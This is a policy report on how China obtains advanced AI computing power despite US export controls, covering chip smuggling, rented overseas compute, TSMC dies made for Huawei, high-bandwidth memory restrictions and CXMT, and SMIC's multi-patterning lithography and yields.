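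The case also shows that enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to a government statement quoted in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The Entity List entry came 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. Singapore is investigating whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and possibly onwards. Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

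### Computing power outside China

A Chinese developer doesn't need to import chips if it can use them abroad. It can buy them through a foreign subsidiary or rent time on chips that another company owns.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence, which was widely reported in June as closing a loophole. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible gap of 18 months in which Chinese firms could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without a licence. It also reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. Any gap lasted less than 17 months, even counting from January 2025, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule that caused the doubt. BIS did not try to undo sales already made, and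 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) allows bona fide data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. China's commerce ministry called the move an abuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

Renting was lawful in most cases until November 2026, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide it. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million chips, which gives a rough sense of the scale of renting. But the rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more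 countries, so part of the forecast may reflect lost sales to customers with no link to China. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

The November rule's threshold equals about 760 H200s, so a Chinese company that wanted 100,000 of them without a licence would have to rent from more than 130 data centres. It could not link those data centres to train one model without crossing the threshold. Small customers can still rent freely. The rule depends heavily on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers, and operators may have commercial reasons not to check carefully.

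One advantage of rented chips for Washington is that it can end China's access to them later, because they stay in countries where it can put pressure on the operator. It has no comparable way to switch off an H200 that has been sold to China.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei obtained the largest known quantity of restricted hardware as dies rather than finished chips. The foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020. Huawei evaded the rule by ordering through other companies, the best known of which was the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, which BIS added to the Entity List in January 2025.

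Gregory Allen of CSIS reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that government officials told him TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies and has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500. Two million dies would make up to a million 910Cs, with the processing power of nearly 800,000 H200s. The real number is lower because some packages fail during assembly and each one needs high-bandwidth memory.

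This case led BIS to issue its January 2025 rule on contract chipmakers. Before the rule, TSMC had to spot suspicious customers. Now the customer, or a packaging company that BIS trusts, has to help show that the chip is harmless. The rule should make another order of this size much harder to place, but Huawei had the dies before BIS issued it.

### How much got through

The routes are easier to compare in terms of H200s, using TPP.

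| Route | Best available estimate | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold legally in 2024 | More than 1 million | About 150,000 |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China | About 10,000 each for several firms | Tens of thousands |
| Licensed H200s in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | About 600,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; central estimate 140,000 | Up to about 140,000 at the central estimate |
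| Computing power rented abroad | $44–62 billion of Nvidia's sales next year at risk from the November rule | Unknown; possibly the largest route |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | More than 2 million | Up to about 800,000 |

The rows cover different periods and some of the estimates are weak, so adding them up would be misleading. They still suggest that smuggling, which gets the most attention in Congress, has supplied less computing power than the TSMC dies and possibly less than legal rentals. Better customs enforcement would not have stopped the dies or the rentals. The dies got through because TSMC did not know who its real customer was, and the rentals were legal because BIS did not regard them as exports.

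It is harder to say how much computing power the controls have denied China. The estimate of more than 2 million chips a year assumes that Chinese companies could buy freely, but Beijing now restricts imports too, which accounts for some of the shortfall in 2026. The controls account for more of it in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies bought slowed-down chips in bulk and paid smugglers for better ones. They would probably have done neither if they had had enough computing power.

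### The bills in Congress

BIS can change its licensing policy whenever the administration wants. It still applies a presumption of denial to licences for Blackwell chips, but IAPS notes that no law stops it from treating them like the H200. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. Another provision covers remote access to chips in data centres abroad.

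The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies track where their exported AI chips are or keep checks on the stock. Tracking could reveal that a server declared for Malaysia had moved to China, which may now take investigators months to establish. It could not help with the TSMC dies, which Huawei put into its own processors. Nvidia has already begun to move toward tracking. On 30 November it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

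Congressional leaders have agreed to attach both bills, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed on 3 December. At that point Congress had not published or passed the combined bill, but leaders expected to publish it within days. Similar provisions have failed late in the process before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

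### Would selling chips slow China's own industry?

Huang argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they keep writing software for them, and Huawei loses customers and the income it needs to improve. On this view, controls on chips do more harm than controls on equipment, because they shield Chinese chip designers from foreign competition.

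The argument assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy American chips, and in 2026 they were not. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government refused most of the deliveries. It would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News. Huawei therefore keeps its protected market whether or not the United States sells. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers make up for their lack of computing power in the short term but do not secure the lasting use of American chips that was supposed to justify them.

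Sales of Nvidia chips may still take some business from Huawei, since a company that receives 10,000 H200s needs fewer Ascends that year. But Beijing can adjust imports to fill shortages without displacing much local production, which would give China the computing power without making it dependent on American chips.

The objection is stronger against a policy that controls chips but not equipment. Chinese chipmakers could then use their extra revenue to buy foreign machines and expand, as Flynn warned in 2020. If they cannot get the machines, they cannot easily make more chips to fill the extra orders. Chip controls are therefore less likely to backfire when equipment controls are strict, so Huang's argument supports tightening equipment controls more than it supports selling H200s.

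## How much does restricting high-bandwidth memory hold China back?

Huawei and other Chinese designers can replace Nvidia's processors with their own, but their AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already bought so much that the control had little visible effect for about a year. By autumn 2026 they were paying several times the usual price for smuggled memory, and Chinese AI chips had become much more expensive. How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, and on the foreign machines it can still buy.

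### Why AI chips need it

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again. Suppose these parameters fill 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it could write at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. With memory that delivered 500 gigabytes per second, the same processor could write at most five. Operators can use each read to serve many users, but then the chip needs more memory to store data for all their conversations.

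The H200 has the same processing performance as its predecessor, the H100. It is a better chip almost entirely because its memory is about 40% faster and 75% larger.

Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips and sends data to the processor through a few narrow channels on the circuit board. An HBM stack sits right beside the processor, which leaves room for far more connections. Each stack has 1,024 data connections in generations up to HBM3E, the one used in the H200. At 9.6 gigabits per second per connection, a stack carries 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or about 1,200 gigabytes per second. SK hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, working with the American chip designer AMD. Every major AI chip maker now uses it, according to AI Frontiers.

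### How memory makers build a stack

The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with metal to make the through-silicon vias.
2. It tests the dies and marks the ones that work.
3. It grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is only a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and the vias reach both sides.
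4. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight, twelve or more of the good ones on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor.
5. It bonds the layers together and fills any gaps between them.

Thin dies crack and warp easily, heat strains the joints, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a stack of *n* layers succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The table uses illustrative rates to show how quickly small losses compound.

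| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Testing dies before stacking them greatly increases the share that end up in working stacks. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, published by SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that only 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass the test. If CXMT stacked its dies untested, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain eight good ones. Because CXMT discards the bad dies first, stacking losses apply only to good dies. Wang and colleagues estimate the stacking yield at 70%, so about 25% of the dies on a wafer (0.35 × 0.70) end up in a working stack.

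A stacking yield of 70% over eight layers means each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The real figure would probably be lower, because taller stacks need thinner dies and are harder to bond.

### What the December 2024 rule covers

BIS justified the control by saying that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. Exporters need a licence for stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres and has a density of about 10.

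License Exception HBM allows direct sales of memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter to the company that designs the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also requires the exporter to be headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country and to have no Chinese parent company.

Above 3.3, BIS presumes it will approve applications for companies with no headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, and deny the rest, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS is therefore likely to approve sales to a European company's plant in China and deny sales to Huawei. The rule also covers software and technical knowledge for HBM.

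The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS then judges the package by the processor's performance. This makes sense for an Nvidia chip, which the chip rules already cover, but it means exports of finished chips also supply China with memory. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. If there really are 600,000 licensed H200s in Hong Kong, they contain 3.6 million stacks of a kind that Samsung and SK hynix are not allowed to sell to Huawei.

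### The stockpile

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. In those four weeks, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million over the previous nine months, while Washington was signalling the control. AI Frontiers, which gives both figures, calculates that the combined stock was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

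The roughly two million logic dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei were enough for a million 910Cs, which would use 8 million stacks. The other 5 million stacks could go into about 625,000 more 910Cs with dies made in China, which have the processing power of about 490,000 H200s. Chinese factories would take between ten months and just over two years to produce that much, at the rates the Institute for Progress estimates. The calculation is rough, because Baidu and others held some of the stock and some packages fail, but it fits the timing of the shortage.

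Prices in China also suggest that the stockpile lasted well into 2025. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later (Stan, *HBM smuggling*, 2026). At the later price, the eight stacks for one 910C would cost $32,000. In September 2026, Huawei was asking more than $37,255 for an Ascend 950DT card, 20–50% above its price two months earlier. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%, and the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026).

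Memory is scarce everywhere and buyers outside China are also paying more, so the export control did not cause all of the price increase in China. The premium Chinese buyers pay over the world price is a better measure of the control's effect. Sources told Reuters that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more, which suggests that the effect is now large.

### The leaks

The exemption for packaged memory has created a smuggling route. Intermediaries attach Samsung or SK hynix memory to a processor too weak to need a licence, export the package as a processor, and have the memory removed in China. Many memory stacks break in the process. AI Frontiers describes Taiwanese companies doing this in late 2024 and early 2025. SemiAnalysis judged that the authorities had contained the problem, because the revenues of the firms involved had returned to normal.

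That judgement looks too optimistic. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, wrote that Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 in partly assembled products and through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. In November The Information again described the use of decoy processors, though TechRadar pointed out that its report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

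Nobody has published a good estimate of how much memory gets through. The jump to $4,000 implies smugglers are bringing in much less than Chinese companies want. BIS could reduce this smuggling without affecting ordinary AI chips, for example by telling packaging firms to treat expensive memory on a nearly useless processor as a warning sign. AI Frontiers recommends a warning like this, along with rewards for whistleblowers.

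### CXMT's progress

CXMT is the Chinese company most likely to challenge the three leading HBM makers. It is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global DRAM revenue, but ordinary memory made up about 99% of its sales in 2025.

In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, sources told Reuters that only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. According to Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), they expected limited production to begin within two months. The August report probably referred to trial runs, since CXMT was still sending samples to chip designers in October. In December, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) stated that limited production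 was under way. It named no source, but the timing fits the schedule Reuters gave.

At these yields, CXMT has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much silicon as SK hynix for each working stack, if their dies are about the same size. One of Reuters' sources also said CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK hynix's older HBM3. SK hynix began mass production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is almost three years behind in starting production and further behind in quality. CXMT may still find buyers, because Chinese chip designers have few other legal sources.

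CXMT has also had commercial reasons to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a much higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's share listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect the Chinese government to push it to make more, and forecast about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT would then have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity, up from 1% in 2025.

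As a rough estimate, if each wafer holds 500 dies and a quarter of them end up in working eight-layer stacks, 30,000 wafers a month would yield about 5.5 million stacks a year. That is enough for nearly 700,000 chips like the 910C, before packaging losses. With SK hynix's yield, the same wafers would supply almost 2 million chips. Matching that yield would therefore increase CXMT's output more than doubling its number of wafers would.

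Forecasts of Chinese HBM production have been too optimistic before. In February 2026, AI Frontiers forecast that China would produce about 7 million stacks that year, enough for 600,000 AI chips. In late November, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delays at CXMT to technical barriers and government orders to use Chinese suppliers. It also reports that Fujian Jinhua, which halted production after the 2018 controls, is making the older HBM2E on a small scale.

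CXMT's history is a reason to doubt the delays will last. It started in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei, and later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It also hired engineers who had worked for Qimonda and for American, Korean and Taiwanese companies. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Stacking memory chips depends heavily on practical experience, and controls on memory and machines do little to stop CXMT from hiring people who have it.

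### Huawei's own memory

Huawei announced its own brand of HBM in September 2025 and now ships it, but has not said who makes it. AI Frontiers thought the most likely manufacturer was CXMT, with Huawei itself and partners as the alternative. If CXMT makes it, the two companies' HBM programmes use the same wafers, so counting them separately would overstate China's supply.

Huawei makes its memory and processors to fit each other, so it does not have to follow the industry's standard design. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), it plans to present a design with twice the density of data connections of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. With more connections, slower dies can deliver the same bandwidth. This could make up for some of the weakness of Chinese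 DRAM, but it would not stop stacks from cracking. A conference paper is also not evidence of large-scale production.

Huawei's dealings with its customers suggest that it still lacks enough high-bandwidth memory of its own. According to The Information's reporting in Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves.

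### Blocking the memory or blocking the tools

A ban on HBM sales works as soon as China's stockpiles run down. Only three companies have to comply, and this costs them little for now because they can sell everything they make to buyers outside China. But the ban stops being effective once CXMT can supply Chinese chip designers, and CXMT needs foreign machines to do that.

Controls on those machines work more slowly. CXMT has bought large numbers of immersion DUV machines from ASML, as well as tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. According to an analysis that AI Frontiers cites, CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. The ban on EUV machines does little to reinforce these controls, because DRAM makers can do without EUV for longer than logic chipmakers can. Micron did not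 use EUV to make the generation of DRAM that CXMT is now approaching.

Tool controls also limit the supply of ordinary DRAM, which is scarce worldwide, because it is made with the same machines as HBM dies. AI Frontiers suggests targeting tools that matter mainly for stacking, such as those for hybrid bonding, which joins layers without metal bumps and allows thinner stacks. The 2024 rule did not cover these tools. Chinese companies including Naura are developing their own machines for assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

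Stacking tools may be the wrong target for now, though. In SemiAnalysis's estimate for eight-layer HBM3, perfect stacking would raise CXMT's overall yield only from 25% to 35%. Raising the share of good dies to 85% instead, a mature level for ordinary DRAM of the same generation, would bring overall yield to 60%. Wang and colleagues still call stacking the main obstacle, which is more plausible for stacks of twelve layers or more. Until CXMT builds those taller stacks in quantity, it has more to gain from the machines that make and inspect the dies.

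Because CXMT is not on the Entity List, only end-use controls apply to many of the general-purpose tools it buys. A toolmaker can sell it a machine believing in good faith that it is for ordinary memory, and CXMT can later use the machine for HBM. A full listing would require a licence whatever the machine was for. With the Footnote 5 marking, it would also cover many tools from countries that BIS has not exempted, such as South Korea.

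BIS left CXMT out when it expanded the list in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which relied on China for 45% of its revenue. BIS reportedly considered listing CXMT again in May 2025, but appears to have dropped the idea during trade talks with Beijing. CXMT is on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits business with the Pentagon and does not stop anyone from selling CXMT machines. Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept CXMT on that list after a review in June 2026 and that CXMT is suing to be removed.

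CXMT was apparently still not on the Entity List in mid-November 2026, when Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on the company (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). Cotton wants to keep CXMT out of the American market, which would take away customers but not restrict the company's equipment purchases.

Even a listing would leave a large gap, because Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep shipping from Japan and the Netherlands under those countries' own rules. The Japanese government has much less legal power than the US government to single out a foreign company. If CXMT does have enough machines to last into 2027, a listing now would have little effect on next year's output. It would do more to slow the expansion that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028, provided that Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar restrictions.

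## How does China make advanced chips without the most advanced lithography machines?

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, prints coarse patterns with immersion DUV machines and then turns each printed line into two or four finer ones. It has made 7 nm chips this way since at least 2022. The method is expensive and ruins many chips, but China already owns far more lithography machines than Huawei's planned AI chips require. A ban on new machine sales would mainly limit how much China can expand production later.

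### What one exposure can print

Much of a chip consists of parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. According to ASML, k1 cannot physically go below 0.25.

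| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Smallest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 71 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 20 nm |
| Newest EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 12 nm |

Real machines come close to these limits. ASML says its 193 nm machines can print 38 nm features, which means a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27.

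Node names such as 7 nm no longer describe any real distance on the chip, but the distances are still well below 76 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes with its newest process. They measured these pitches:

| Part of the chip | Pitch | Method with immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Fins, the ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
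| Lowest layer of wires | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next three layers of wires | 38–44 nm | Double patterning |
| Layers above | 80 nm or more | One exposure |

An EUV machine could in principle print all of these in one exposure.

### Double and quadruple patterning

The usual form of double patterning works roughly as follows:

1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching machine carves them into a temporary layer.
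2. A deposition machine coats the tops and sides of the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine strips the film from all the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A further etch removes the original lines. Each has left two walls behind, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The fab etches the layer below through the gaps between the walls.
6. The lithography machine exposes the wafer again, sometimes more than once, to mark where the circuit needs breaks in the lines.

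Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new lines. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints its fins at a pitch of 128 nm, which becomes 64 nm after the first round and 32 nm after the second.

A fab can also split the pattern between two masks, printing every other line with the first and the remaining lines with the second, but the masks must be precisely aligned. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide and the second mask is 3 nm out of place, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. Wires too close together can short-circuit, and a connection meant for one wire may touch its neighbour. The wall method avoids this error because both walls form on the same line. But the cuts still have to be in the right place, and a film that is slightly too thick shifts the spacing everywhere. The narrowest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between widths of about 21.5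 and 24 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner take as a sign of quadruple patterning.

The extra steps also take up machine time and require more masks. At 5 nm, a layer that needs one or two exposures with EUV needs at least four with DUV, according to an article on SemiWiki. Every step can spoil some chips too. If 40 added steps each ruin 0.5% of the chips, the fab loses 18% of its output.

A chipmaker without EUV needs more deposition and etching machines for each wafer, because these machines do much of the additional processing. Controls on them are therefore more valuable.

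### What SMIC has made

TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, so SMIC was using a proven method. SMIC was selling its own 7 nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. The first were cryptocurrency-mining chips, which are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory.

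In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC used its second 7 nm process, N+2, which it had been developing since at least early 2020, so much of the work came before the October 2022 export controls. Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14 nm equipment at more advanced nodes. CSIS concluded that by 2021 SMIC mainly lacked experience with the machines it already had.

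Progress towards 5 nm has been slower. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC would make 5 nm processors for Huawei that year. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed it as an improved 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process, but less than the roughly 138 million of TSMC's 5 nm process.

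The phone chip also uses a lot of power. Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core on whole-number calculations, and it uses 1 watt while Huawei's uses 4.5. Huawei's design accounts for part of this gap and SMIC's process for the rest.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with a future N+4 process. SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on more wiring layers, and they expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the last step. The research group Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond 5 nm-class density before the end of the decade.

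Huawei is stacking two layers of logic on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into a given area without finer lithography, but a chip works only if both layers do. Huawei is starting with phone chips and will not use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with a 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Restrictions that name only SMIC will matter less as other fabs learn the process.

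### Cost and yield

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in April 2026 that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20%. They cite a March 2025 news article, but the cost figure is older and matches one the Financial Times reported in February 2024. Three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the newspaper that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*.

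The original figure was therefore a price, and it dates from before SMIC had a 5 nm-class chip on the market. SMIC's costs could be higher than that price if subsidies cover part of them. According to the same report, SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If a wafer costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much and yields a third as many working chips, each working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much.

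Newer estimates mostly concern AI chips made with the 7 nm processes:

- In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a goal of 60%, according to Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.
- CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20% in 2025, as relayed in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.
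- The bank Morgan Stanley expected 30% for Huawei's AI dies by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.
- Bloomberg reported about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware.

None of these figures is a measurement, and a teardown cannot show how many other chips failed. The 40% estimate may also be too high for SMIC, since many 910Cs contain dies that TSMC made. A reasonable yield estimate for large AI dies is 20–40%, with 30% in the middle.

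Die size explains some of the spread. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies with no defects is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is defects per unit area and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. This is probably why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950.

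### How many machines Huawei needs

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that China's immersion machines could make advanced chips in far greater numbers than Huawei needs. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers took 70% of them, or about 90, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). Each machine processes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine running nonstop would make about 2.4 million wafer passes a year (275 × 8,760). The American Enterprise Institute concludes that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

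That is somewhat high by the paper's own figures. A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need two to four exposures each, for a total of 92 to 116 passes. Ninety machines making 217 million passes a year could then process 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers, or more if the fab used older machines for the coarse layers, as fabs usually do.

Huawei needs far fewer wafers. Its target for 2026 was up to 1.6 million dies, according to people quoted by Bloomberg in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, excluding partial dies at the edge. At a yield of 30%, 24 of them would work, so Huawei would need about 67,000 wafers to reach 1.6 million dies. Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2025 is in the same range, at 7,000 wafers a month, or 84,000 a year, mainly for Huawei's AI chips.

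The table covers other yields and the smaller die. It uses a capacity of about 10,300 wafers a year per machine, assuming that each machine achieves half its theoretical maximum throughput and that all 116 passes need an immersion machine.

| Die | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 1.6 million dies | Immersion machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 18% | 14 | 111,000 | 11 |
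| Ascend 910C | 30% | 24 | 67,000 | 7 |
| Ascend 910C | 40% | 32 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ascend 950 | 35% | 50 | 32,000 | 4 |
| Ascend 950 | 48% | 69 | 23,000 | 3 |

The yields of 18% and 35% follow from Epoch AI's phone-chip example. The 48% figure assumes the defect density that would produce a 30% yield on the 910C.

The target of 1.6 million dies is uncertain. It included dies that Huawei already had in stock, so SMIC had to make fewer. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which would take about 3 million dies at two per chip. That would require about 100,000 wafers and ten machines, assuming the mix of chips Epoch AI expects and the defect density it uses as an example. Even if the newer process needed twice as many passes, 20 machines would be enough, and China has several hundred.

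### Why SMIC is still short of capacity

The supply of advanced wafers is nevertheless tight. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. Estimates of that capacity vary widely. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year. In February 2026, Nikkei put China's output at fewer than 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Part of the difference could be because a new fab may have capacity that it cannot yet use.

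Under the assumptions above, even 20,000 wafers a month would need only about 23 immersion machines. The rest of the fleet doesn't add to the total for several reasons.

Fabs stop lithography machines for maintenance and calibration, and use some of the machines' time to run test wafers or repeat faulty exposures. The calculation above therefore halves the maximum.

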